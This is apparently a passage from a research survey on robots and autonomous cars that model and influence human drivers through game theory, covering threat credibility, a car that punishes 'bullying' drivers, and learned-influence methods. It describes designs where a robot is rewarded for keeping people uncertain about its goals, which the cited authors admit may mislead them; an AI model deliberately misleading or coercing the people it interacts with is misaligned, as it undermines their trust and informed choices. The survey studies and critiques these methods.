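A driver makes room for a car that is edging in because the car might keep coming. Edging in works as a threat to hold course, so it stops working when the driver no longer believes the threat.

Suppose a driver with θ = 1 in the merging example believes with probability *q* that the robot will move in fully and stay there. Otherwise the driver expects the robot to settle for a quarter of a lane more than the driver has made room for, which is its best move once *b* is fixed. The driver's expected reward is

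$$-b^2-q(1-b)^2-(1-q)(0.25)^2,$$

which is highest at *b* = *q*/(1 + *q*). The table shows what the robot then earns by holding its course or retreating.

| Driver's belief *q* | Driver's response *b* | Robot's reward if it holds | Robot's reward if it retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 |

Retreating gives the robot a higher reward in every row, so a robot that treats each meeting as a separate game and can retreat without penalty will always do so. The driver sees this and lowers *q*. Suppose the driver has already seen four cars hold their course and none retreat, and takes *q* to be the share that held. After four retreats *q* is 0.5, and after twelve it is 0.25. The robot's reward falls from 1.25 towards 0.25. A robot that always held its course would keep *q* at 1 and get a reward of 1 every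 time. The retreating robot's total reward is higher for the first seven meetings but falls behind at the eighth.

Lost credibility is also easy to mistake for a change in the driver's reward. For any θ, the driver's response is *q*θ/(1 + *q*θ), so doubt has the same effect as a smaller θ. A driver with θ = 1 who believes the threat with probability 0.25 gives way by 0.2, as does a driver with θ = 0.25 who believes it completely. A robot that updates only its estimate of θ would conclude that the driver minds small gaps less than before.

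A real car, however, can hardly hold its course against a driver who makes no room. The reward of −2 for doing so represents a crash or near-crash, and people know that engineers build automated cars to avoid crashes. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) recounts a similar argument that pedestrians hesitate in front of a human driver who may not stop, but would cross more boldly in front of an automated car that they trust to stop.

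Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried to restore some of the threat. In their model, a vehicle and a pedestrian on crossing paths repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small chance that the vehicle won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to yield. This works even without a risk of injury, because pedestrians also want to avoid a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

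They tested this with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and had the pedestrians take small steps. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. The model fitted their behaviour best with a collision counted as equivalent to only three seconds of lost time, whereas the vehicle's own controller used 100 seconds. A human passenger could cut the power at any moment, and did so three times. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. The threat of a collision did not deter them because they knew the vehicle would not hit them.

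A car's willingness to yield makes a large difference to who goes first. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how 50 drivers in virtual reality dealt with three kinds of automated car at a four-way intersection. Their trial counts give these totals:

| Automated car | Trials | Human went first |
|---|---|---|
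| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Imitates human drivers | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

The car that always yielded still went first in about a quarter of its trials, so people did not take every opportunity it gave them. The totals do not separate what drivers had learned about a car from how they reacted to its movements at the time.

### A car that punishes bullying

A leader that expects to meet the same person again can commit to a rule that covers many encounters. Game theory's folk theorem holds that players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish each other in later rounds. Punishment usually costs the punisher something too. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the punishment that costs the leader least:

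$$\max_{\pi_R}\;J_R\big(\pi_R,\pi_H^{*}(\pi_R)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_H\big(\pi_R,\pi_H^{*}(\pi_R)\big)\le\kappa.$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_H$ are the robot's and the human's expected rewards, $\pi_H^{*}(\pi_R)$ is the human's best response to the robot's policy, and κ is the most reward the robot will let the human get. Without this cap, this is the ordinary Stackelberg problem.

The researchers tried it in an online game with a one-lane bridge. A self-driving car approached from one end and a participant's car from the other, and whichever started closer had the right of way. In each of 20 rounds, participants earned 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. If a participant drove onto the bridge out of turn, the self-driving car backed off to avoid a collision. Cooper and colleagues counted this as bullying, and also counted cases where a participant kept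 the self-driving car from finishing within the 26-second limit.

The control group's car stayed cautious whatever happened. The experimental group's car followed the same right-of-way rules until a participant bullied it. In the next round, the car took the bridge and blocked the way for about 18 seconds, which left the participant with at most two cents. The car went back to cooperating once the participant behaved.

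An ordinary Stackelberg leader would have taken the bridge first in every round, regardless of right of way. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used to compute the car's policy, going first was worth about 12 cents to the human, and waiting for a car that crossed promptly was worth about 10. Bullying therefore gained the human about two cents, and the punishment took away eight or more.

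| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied only once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Described their own driving as fair | 32% | 73% |

Of the 31 people who bullied the punishing car, 14 stopped after one time, while nobody who bullied the cautious car did (p = .0016). The other 17 bullied the punishing car again, although most of them stopped after a few rounds. The comparison excludes people who never bullied, which is reasonable because the two cars behaved identically until the first offence. One participant in the control group described the cautious car as "completely submissive".

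The punishing car also honked when a participant bullied it and throughout the punishment. In informal tests without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the honking and the punishment, though participants' comments mostly mention the lost money.

The threat is credible because the car can carry it out without endangering anyone. Blocking the bridge delays the car itself, so a planner that optimised each round separately would never do it. This car does it because its program fixes the response in advance. A participant could escape punishment only by bullying in the last round.

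This strategy would be hard to apply on a road. The car would have to recognise a driver who had bullied it before, perhaps weeks earlier, and blocking that driver would also hold up everyone behind. Drivers have an easier task because the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a driver can treat them all as the same robot and apply what they learned from one to the others.

### How drivers treat automated cars on real roads

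Traffic researchers call the way drivers adjust to automated cars "behavioural adaptation". Field experiments have found it in some manoeuvres but not in others. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that the experiments' results conflict on whether it depends on how the car drives or on how much people trust the technology.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a road test near Rozenburg in the Netherlands that kept the driving of a test car constant and changed only its appearance. Eighteen men drove their own cars near the test car over ten runs, and the same professional drove the test car every time. In six runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

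Participants signalled the last moment they would pull out in front of the approaching car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when it appeared to be automated (p = .001). Since the car drove the same way in both conditions, this difference must have come from what people expected of an automated car. Participants who then read that the car drove very safely accepted even smaller gaps, while a warning that it might miss things had no significant effect. How closely people followed the car did not depend on its appearance. Soni and colleagues suggest that people take more risks in front of an automated car because they expect it to keep a safe distance, whereas behind it they have to keep that distance themselves.

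In this test, drivers who followed the apparently automated car before accelerating past it also tended to pull back in closer ahead of it over repeated encounters (r = −0.509, p = .005). Drivers who overtook without slowing down first showed no such trend. The trend may partly reflect what participants read about the car before their last three runs with it, because the favourable version of that information by itself made people pull in closer.

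Recordings from public roads cover many more drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. When the cars were travelling at similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. But 9.1 per cent of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under five metres, compared with 14.4 per cent of those in front of human drivers.

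Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Drivers may exploit a car that they know will yield. Or they may have noticed that it brakes reliably, in which case a smaller gap is less risky.

Either kind of learning may explain only part of the difference. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for human-driven targets, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. The Waymo also tends to leave more space ahead of itself, which may change where people cut in. The distance figures are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. This should be impossible given how the two measures are defined.

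Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same Waymo dataset but declined to draw firm conclusions about traffic from it because of its inaccuracies. They estimated the payoffs in 7,636 lane changes and rarely found the game of Chicken, in which both players get their worst result if neither yields. The merging example has this structure, so such struggles over who yields may be uncommon in everyday lane changes. But the data include only completed lane changes, which leaves out any standoff that ended with a driver giving up. When Chung and colleagues simulated repeated encounters with their estimated payoffs, drivers became more cooperative over time, whatever the share of automated cars.

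They also describe a study that applied inverse reinforcement learning to Waymo data and found that drivers' estimated rewards differ when they follow an automated car. The estimates could differ even if drivers want the same things, because they may have different beliefs about how an automated car ahead will behave. The same ambiguity arises between *q* and θ in the merging example.

None of these comparisons follows the same drivers for months. Anecdotes suggest that some people do learn to take advantage. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop.

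In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. Waymo has since made its cars "more confidently assertive", and a product director told her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Drivers who learned to expect the older behaviour now have to learn the new one, and gaps measured around the more deferential cars may not show how people treat the current ones.

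## Models of a human who adapts to the robot

The nested optimisation uses a fixed human model, so the planner can't prepare for drivers who relearn what a car will do. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in steps. Some let the person's idea of the payoffs change, others let the person's strategy change according to a fixed rule, and one framework lets the rule change as well. Each step brings the model closer to real people and gives the robot more to learn.

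### A person who learns what the robot can do

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) keeps the Stackelberg game but assumes the follower is mistaken about the payoffs. In its example, a person and a robot arm clear a table together over several rounds. The person can put cups in a blue bin, move the bins or empty a water bottle. The robot can reach for one bottle, reach for both or stay idle.

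At first, the person does not know two things about the robot. The robot has no information about where a green bin stands, so when it moves it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle when it is full. The payoff table shows how many objects end up in the bins, which is the reward for both players.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
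|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches for the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches for both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot knows this table and moves first in each round. The person then chooses the best response according to their own version of the table, so at first they only clear cups. After each round, with probability α, they learn the true payoffs in the row the robot just played. Otherwise they learn nothing. The researchers set α to 0.9.

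The robot must therefore choose between using what the person already knows and showing them something new. Over three rounds, staying idle earns 6. Reaching for the nearer bottle every time earns 6.78 on average, because the person soon learns to move the bin. The best plan is to reach for both bottles, even though this clears nothing in the first round, because the person then learns to empty the bottle and the expected total is 7.56. With only two rounds, the robot would do better to stay idle and earn 4, because the person would learn too late to make up for the failed first round.

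How hard this plan is to compute depends on whether the robot can tell what the person has learned. If it can't, each row may be untried, possibly learned or certainly learned, so *m* robot actions give 3<sup>*m*</sup> states, or 59,049 for ten actions. If it can, the computation grows only in proportion to *m* times the number of rounds. Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that in this case the robot should stop teaching after its first success and keep playing the best row the person knows. If a better row were worth revealing later, it would have been worth revealing earlier, with more rounds left to benefit from it.

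The experiment tested the model with 60 people, who each cleared the table three times. The comparison robot assumed that one demonstration could teach a person the whole table. It reached for the nearer bottle first, because that clears one object instead of none, and then for both, expecting the person to have emptied the far bottle. In one condition, six of ten people had not emptied it, because they had seen no sign of a problem with it. The robot that assumed people learn one row at a time earned 42 per cent more in that condition. It earned 52 per cent more in another condition, where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and gave the robot their answers. The overall effect was significant (p < .001).

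A robot with a wrong model of how people learn can do worse than one that assumes they learn nothing. By the payoffs above, a robot that assumes no learning would stay idle and earn 6, while the comparison robot's plan is worth only 4.6 if people really learn one row at a time. The experiment did not include a robot that assumes no learning.

The assumed learning rate was also too high. After seeing the robot fail once, 73 per cent of people emptied the bottle, rather than the assumed 90 per cent, although everyone did by the third round. In simulations with random payoffs, the one-row model's advantage shrank with more rounds, because the simulated people eventually learned everything whichever model the robot used.

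The model assumes that everyone learns at the same rate, that nobody forgets, and that the robot knows the true payoffs from the start. It also covers only one person and one robot with identical goals. A driver, unlike a person clearing a table, may have a reason to use what they learn against the robot.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to someone operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control. The person has an internal model of how the robot responds to commands, and revises it by acting and watching the outcome. The robot uses a model of this learning process to choose actions that improve the person's internal model and make them a better operator. This approach still requires an accurate model of how the person learns.

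### Learning a strategy without a reward function

These robots reason about what a person is trying to achieve, but *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) drops the human's reward function. In its example, an autonomous car slows for no apparent reason and the driver behind slows too. The next time they meet, the driver goes round the car without hesitating. To prepare for that, the car needs to predict which strategy the driver will use next time and how its own driving affects that strategy, but it does not need to know why the driver changed.

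Their method, LILI, assumes that the other player keeps one latent strategy *z* throughout an interaction and may change it before the next:

$$z^{i+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid z^i,\tau^i)$$

Here *i* counts interactions, and τ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards during one of them. The robot never observes *z*. It trains three neural networks:

- The encoder reads the record of the last interaction and outputs a short list of numbers, which is its prediction of *z* for the coming one.
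- The decoder takes that prediction, together with what the robot does in the coming interaction, and predicts the rewards and states that will follow.
- The policy chooses the robot's actions from the current state and the predicted *z*.

The encoder and decoder learn together from the decoder's errors, without any labels for the strategies. The reward for a manoeuvre depends on what the other player is doing, so the decoder can predict well only if *z* carries information about the other player's behaviour. The numbers in *z* need not match anything a person would call a strategy, such as "cautious" or "aggressive".

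Influence comes from the way the policy is trained. It maximises reward over the whole series of interactions,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,z^i)\Big],$$

where *H* is the number of time steps in an interaction and γ, a number below one, discounts later interactions. The policy can therefore accept a worse result today if that leads the other player to a better strategy tomorrow.

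In one simulation, the robot chased a hidden target that moved around a circle. The target moved one way if the robot had finished the previous interaction inside the circle and the other way if it had finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current interaction got as close to the target as it could each time. The full version alternated between overshooting and undershooting to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, where it was easiest to reach.

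Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. A blocker that learned without modelling the striker stopped 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, and one using LILI stopped 91 per cent. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. With LILI, the striker aimed left 41 per cent of the time, compared with a third for a version of LILI that ignored future shots. No blocker could raise that share above half, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

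The evidence with people was much more limited. One expert took 40 shots against each of two robot blockers. The one with LILI's strategy prediction stopped 29, and the one without it stopped 18. But the LILI version tested here ignored future shots, so the result shows that the robot could anticipate a person, but not whether it could influence one. The full version was too brittle to use because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a human shot was slightly off.

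LILI also does worse when the other player has a longer memory. In the circle task, its average reward was −0.72 when the target reacted only to the last interaction, −1.74 for the last five and −4.49 for the last eleven. A robot with no model of the target scored −5.16. Xie and colleagues argue that people usually react to a short history because their memory and attention are limited. That may hold for air hockey, but drivers can form their view of robot cars over months of encounters.

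### Making the other player easier to predict

A player who keeps changing strategy is hard to learn about. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, had the robot encourage the other player to stop changing. Their method, SILI, adds a term to the robot's reward that penalises any difference between consecutive predicted strategies:

$$R_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}}-\beta\,d(z^{i},z^{i-1})$$

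Here *d* measures the distance between two strategies, and β, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter, is the weight on stability. In one task, the robot did best with β between 0.4 and 0.8. With a smaller weight it never learned to stabilise the other player, and with a larger one it neglected the task.

In a simulated driving task, a fast robot car had to pass a slower car repeatedly. If the robot moved to the left lane early enough, the slower car kept to the right the next time. Otherwise, the slower car cut into whichever lane the robot had last used. SILI learned to move left early and was the only method tested that learned to avoid every collision.

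This works only if some robot behaviour keeps the other player's strategy constant, and it works well only if that strategy is a good one for the robot. A driver who never gives way, for example, has a constant strategy that is bad for the robot. Wang and colleagues mostly studied tasks in which all the strategies were equally good for the robot, and tested the method only in simulation.

### People who follow different rules

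LILI and SILI assume that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. For instance, if the robot car passes on the left today, every driver moves left tomorrow. But one driver may move left to block the car, another may move right to let it by, and a third may ignore it.

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) lets partners differ in how they change strategy. Its encoder reads the last four interactions instead of one, because a single interaction may show a partner's strategy but not how the partner changes it. Retraining the whole system for each new person could take thousands of interactions, so the robot keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. Among the behaviours it learned with earlier partners, it then picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward for the new one.

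They tested this with 18 people and a robot arm. In each of 35 rounds, the robot chose how far to push each of four coloured blocks across a table, and the person stacked them. The robot earned more reward when the tower matched an order it never revealed. RILI learned to space out the blocks so that people picked them up in a useful order. SILI often left all four at a similar distance, and people then built more or less random towers. RILI earned significantly more reward over the last five rounds (p < .001).

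The researchers told each participant how to build, for example from the top down, because they expected that otherwise everyone would build from the bottom up. The study therefore shows that the robot can work out which of several rules a person is using. It does not test people who change the rule in response to the robot, and the participants had no goal that conflicted with the robot's. The statistical test also treats 90 towers from 18 people as independent results, which overstates the certainty.

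Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, separated the strategy from the rule:

$$z^{i+1}=g(z^i,\tau^i,\phi)$$

φ describes how this person changes strategy. It is unrelated to the driving features in the learned reward function. One encoder estimates *z* from each interaction, and another estimates φ from the last four values of *z*. The policy also receives the uncertainty of these estimates, so the robot can choose a safer action when the uncertainty is high.

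In a simulated chase lasting 30,000 interactions, the partner's rule had a 1 per cent chance of changing after each interaction, so the robot met about 300 rules. By the end, it performed about as well as a robot that could see the strategy directly. After its training stopped, it still did well with the first five partners. The researchers then introduced new rules based on how online participants said they would evade the robot. Performance dropped, then recovered over the next 1,000 interactions, which would take about two years for a commuter who met the same car twice every working day.

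Parekh and Losey also give a guarantee for partners the robot has not met. If its average cost with *N* partners is $C_N$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected cost over the whole population is at most

$$C_N+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where KL measures how far the robot's learned estimates of *z* and φ have moved from the distribution it started with. With 20 partners and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is at least 0.36 even if KL is zero, so the guarantee is loose until the robot has met many more people. It also requires that the robot has stopped learning and that new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

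In a game of tag on a screen, 22 people hid somewhere on a circle and the robot tried to reach them. The robot started with no experience and kept learning from one participant to the next, for 15,000 rounds in total. It caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI did. Another measure was whether the robot influenced where people hid. It started near the top of the circle, so it gained if people hid in the upper half. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people did so significantly more often than with LILI (p < .001).

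The result on influence is weaker than the one on catching people. The 22 participants played 15,000 rounds, about 680 each, so the last 1,000 rounds came from about two of them. Their individual habits could explain the difference.

In another study, a physical robot arm trained for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners and then played 30 rounds with each person, trying to choose the same blocks as they did. Parekh and Losey again report higher rewards than with LILI. Training in simulation reduces the number of rounds the robot needs with real people, but it depends on designers simulating roughly the right kinds of people. Parekh and Losey simulated partners who were competitive, collaborative or indifferent to the robot.

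These methods still model a change of rule as a shift in φ that is random from the robot's point of view. The robot can notice that a driver has stopped yielding and adjust, but it cannot predict that cutting in once more will make the driver stop yielding.

### Learning influence from recordings

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use existing recordings of people interacting with one another, so the robot does not have to experiment on anyone. Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a high-reward policy from a fixed set of data, and can combine pieces of behaviour from different recordings, called stitching. In a cooking task, a robot might infer that putting a plate next to someone will lead them to start plating the food, even if nobody in the recordings tried to influence a partner like that. Hong, Levine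 and Dragan report that existing offline methods can find influence strategies that are missing from the data.

Stitching could help with the problem in the merging study by Swamy and colleagues, where a neural network never learned to cut in because its recordings contained no successful examples. But stitching can only join recorded steps, so if every recorded driver met only mild intrusions, the data contains no reactions to strong ones. Recordings of people interacting with each other may also mislead a robot, since drivers in the Dutch road test accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that looked automated.

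### A rule that changes because of the robot

Sagheb and colleagues call even the latent-strategy methods static, because in them a person's strategy always changes in the same pattern. Their own human model has three layers:

$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t)$$

The first line gives the person's action, which depends on the state of the world and the current strategy *z*. The second describes how the strategy changes in the short term, following a rule φ, and the third describes how φ itself changes over the long term. The robot's actions appear in the last two lines, so the robot can affect both what a driver does at the next meeting and how the driver will react to it months later.

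The merging example shows what the third layer adds. In the repeated version, the strategy *z* is the driver's belief *q* that the robot will hold its course. One possible rule φ is the counting rule from that calculation, which sets *q* to the share of cars that have held their course. Another driver might count in the same way at first but stop believing the threat at all once the robot has retreated three times. The robot's own behaviour then changes this driver's rule. The table gives the robot's total reward over 12 meetings with each driver.

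| Robot's plan | Driver who keeps counting | Driver who gives up after three retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat every time | 10.64 | 5.69 |
| Hold every time | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Hold 6 times, then retreat 6 times | 12.86 | 10.36 |
| Hold 9 times, then retreat 3 times | 12.64 | 12.64 |

A planner that treats each meeting as a separate game retreats every time. A planner that models how *q* changes, but assumes the counting rule is permanent, builds credibility by holding in six meetings and uses up that credibility by retreating in the other six. That plan is best for the driver who keeps counting, but poor for the driver who gives up. If the robot assigns equal probability to the two drivers, it should hold nine times. Compared with holding six times, this loses 0.22 with the first driver and gains 2.28 with the second.

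In practice, the robot has to infer *q* and φ from the driver's actions. Sagheb and colleagues model this task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "mixed observability" means that the robot sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. Here the full state is (*s*, *z*, φ). The robot sees the positions and speeds in *s* and keeps a belief about *z* and φ, which it updates after each human action. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, given how each action will change the world, the person and its own belief. This resembles Hu and Fisac's dual-control planner, with a changing person in place of an unknown type of driver.

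Older methods follow from this framework if the designer simplifies it. The Stackelberg planner takes three steps:

1. Let the person see the robot's whole plan $\mathbf{a}_R$, and set *z* equal to that plan.
2. Remove φ.
3. Let the person choose the actions with the highest reward, given *z*.

The robot knows its own plan, so nothing is hidden any more and it needs no belief. What remains is the nested optimisation.

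The latent-strategy methods treat *z* as hidden but φ as constant. They plan as if the robot will learn the hidden part of the state at the next step, so it has no reason to choose actions that would reveal it. The robot then treats its best estimate of *z* and φ as correct.

The derivation shows what each method leaves out, but not that the extra layer is necessary. *z* and φ could be combined into a single, larger strategy that changes by a fixed rule, without changing the mathematics. The framework also assumes that $g_l$, the rule by which φ changes, is fixed. A designer still has to specify what φ could be, and a planner whose list of possible rules omits the one drivers actually follow can fail in the same way as a planner with the wrong reward function.

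### How well the framework performed in simulation

Sagheb and colleagues first compared their framework with the Stackelberg planner on a simulated highway, where the robot again tried to slow a driver down. The simulated driver started as a follower but switched to leading if the robot had cut in during more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to following. Over 100 encounters, the robot using their framework slowed the driver more, had fewer collisions and earned more reward (p < .001 for each).

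This is close to a best case, because the framework's φ had two possible values, leading and following, the same two roles the simulated driver switched between. The Stackelberg planner could represent only one of them. The simulation therefore shows what a robot gains from the right model of adaptation, but not how it would do with a slightly wrong one.

The comparison with latent-strategy methods used Parekh and Losey's algorithm in three tasks: chasing someone round a circle, passing a car, and reaching for the same object as a partner. In each task, both robots interacted 100 times with each of 50 simulated people. The robot using the framework influenced them more often than the latent-strategy robot in all three tasks (p < .001). When a simulated person switched rules, the latent-strategy robot had to learn the new pattern, while the framework already allowed for such a switch.

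One hundred interactions is very few for a method that trained on 30,000 in its own paper. Part of the framework's advantage may come from starting with a model of the person instead of learning one from experience. This helps when the robot has little time with each person, but only if someone has supplied a good model.

### Twenty drivers and 180 encounters each

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the framework with 20 people, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals on a highway and at an intersection. Each person encountered each of three versions of the autonomous car 30 times per setting, for 180 encounters per person. The car and the participants had the same opposing goals as in the study with 36 encounters.

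Participants met three versions of the car in a balanced random order. One used the Stackelberg planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the framework. The noisy version tested whether people had been getting past the original car just because it was easy to predict.

| Measure | Framework compared with Stackelberg | Framework compared with noise |
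|---|---|---|
| Human's progress, highway | Less (p < .001) | Less (p < .001) |
| Human's progress, intersection | Less (p < .001) | Less (p < .001) |
| Collisions, intersection | Fewer (p < .001) | Fewer (p < .001) |
| Collisions, highway | – | No clear difference (p = .87) |

In the researchers' example paths, all three cars slowed people down at first. By the end, drivers had found ways around the Stackelberg and noisy cars, but the car using the framework still crossed the intersection ahead of the driver. The researchers suggest that collisions stayed common on the highway because drivers could weave between lanes as they kept trying to pass, while at an intersection it is clearer who should go first.

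The tests of progress and collisions have 599 degrees of freedom, which matches 20 people times 30 encounters. They treat repeated encounters with the same person as independent, so the p-values are too small. They also compare averages over all the encounters, so a car that held people back more from the start would pass even if its influence faded as fast as the others'. The evidence that influence lasted therefore comes mainly from how behaviour changed over the 30 encounters, which these tests do not measure.

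It is also unclear why the framework worked. Participants said its car was harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < .05) and the noisy car (p < .001), and that they changed their driving more because of it. The car may have been anticipating how drivers would adapt, or drivers may have been unable to adapt to a car they couldn't predict. The noisy car rules out only the simplest version of the second explanation, that any random variation would have the same effect. A comparison with an equally unpredictable car that had no model of adaptation would help separate the two explanations.

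Thirty encounters in a laboratory session also differ from a year of commuting. The participants, 16 men and four women with an average age of about 24, had no chance to discuss the car with other drivers or forget about it between encounters.

### More than one person

The full decision problem can be solved exactly only for small tasks. In their simulations and in this study, Sagheb and colleagues used POMCPOW, an algorithm that looks for a good action by sampling possible futures. For larger problems, they suggest simplifying the framework, as they did with a one-step approximation that they tested on a drone.

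Additional people make the problem much larger, because each has their own *z* and φ. If the robot distinguishes five strategies and four rules, it has to track 20 combinations for one driver and 8,000 for three. Sagheb and colleagues say that the theory extends to several people but that nobody yet knows which simplifications would make it practical. Xie and colleagues also expect their method to extend to more players, but they too tested it with only one at a time.

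In all of these models, the person learns only from their own encounters with the robot, but people also learn from encounters they watch. A driver who sees the robot back down for the car ahead can lower *q* before meeting the robot.

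## When influence informs, misleads or manipulates

If drivers stop giving way once they learn that a robot backs down, one remedy is to keep them from learning it. Sagheb and colleagues tried this in the earlier of their two papers by making robots harder to predict. For the same kind of game, Karabag and colleagues instead advise that the robot act so that people can quickly work out its strategy. Each group tested its own approach on people and found that it helped the robot.

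### Robots that are hard to read

Sagheb and colleagues start from the nested optimisation and change it in one of three ways:

- The robot adds random noise to its planned actions, within limits that make it unlikely that the noise will cause a crash.
- The robot earns a bonus for taking a path unlike those of earlier meetings.
- The robot earns a bonus for leaving the person unsure of its reward function.

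With the third change, the robot's reward becomes

$$R_R=\sum_{t} r_R(s^t,u_R^t,u_H^t)+\lambda\,H(p^{i+1}).$$

Here $p^{i+1}$ is the person's belief, at the next meeting, about one part of the robot's reward, such as whether it penalizes collisions. *H* is entropy, as in the planner that probed drivers, and λ is the weight on the bonus. That planner chose actions to reduce its own uncertainty about the person, whereas this one chooses actions to increase the person's uncertainty about the robot. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may "mislead" people, and that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions.

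The first tests of the changes used five types of simulated driver, two of which imitated participants from the 36-encounter study. The robot that hid its reward slowed every type of driver more than the ordinary Stackelberg planner or noise alone did.

They then tested the third change on 11 people, who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks and build a tower. Each time, a drone flew across their path. It earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for a collision, so it did best when the person waited. If the person insisted on going first, the drone reversed. The Stackelberg drone always gave way once the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone switched at random between giving way at a shorter distance and at a longer one. Each person met each drone 25 times, and the Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001). (The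 2025 framework paper reports the same experiment and calls the second controller a one-step approximation of its larger decision problem.)

The statistics are hard to reconcile with the design. Even if every crossing counted as independent, 11 people and 25 crossings would give 274 degrees of freedom, not 327. Reversing time depends on the drone's rule as well as on the person, so a drone that gives way later may reverse less even if people walk as before. A third drone that always used the shorter distance would have shown how much of the difference came from unpredictability.

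The study also provides little evidence about whether influence lasted. The Stackelberg drone reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the increase was not significant (one-sided p = .09). The other drone may have had more influence from the start.

### Robots that are easy to read

Karabag and colleagues illustrate their advice with a car that has the right of way and a pedestrian who wants to cross. Each cell gives the car's reward first, then the pedestrian's.

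| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The −8 represents an emergency stop. A pedestrian who crosses without waiting risks a fine, so the pedestrian's best outcome is to wait and have the car stop.

Suppose the car stops with probability *p* and the pedestrian knows *p*. Waiting earns the pedestrian 2*p* on average and crossing earns 1, so the pedestrian waits if *p* is above one half. The car then earns 2(1 − *p*) on average, so it should stop just over half the time, for a reward of almost 1. But a pedestrian who has met the car only once expects it to do the same again, so about half the time the pedestrian crosses in front of a car that may well proceed. The car's average reward at the second meeting is then −1.5, whereas a car that always stopped would earn 0.

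The researchers tested this with 24 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove up to a T-junction and were given the pedestrian's payoffs, while an automated car on the through road had the car's payoffs. There were six types of automated car, with stopping probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Each participant met two types, 15 times each.

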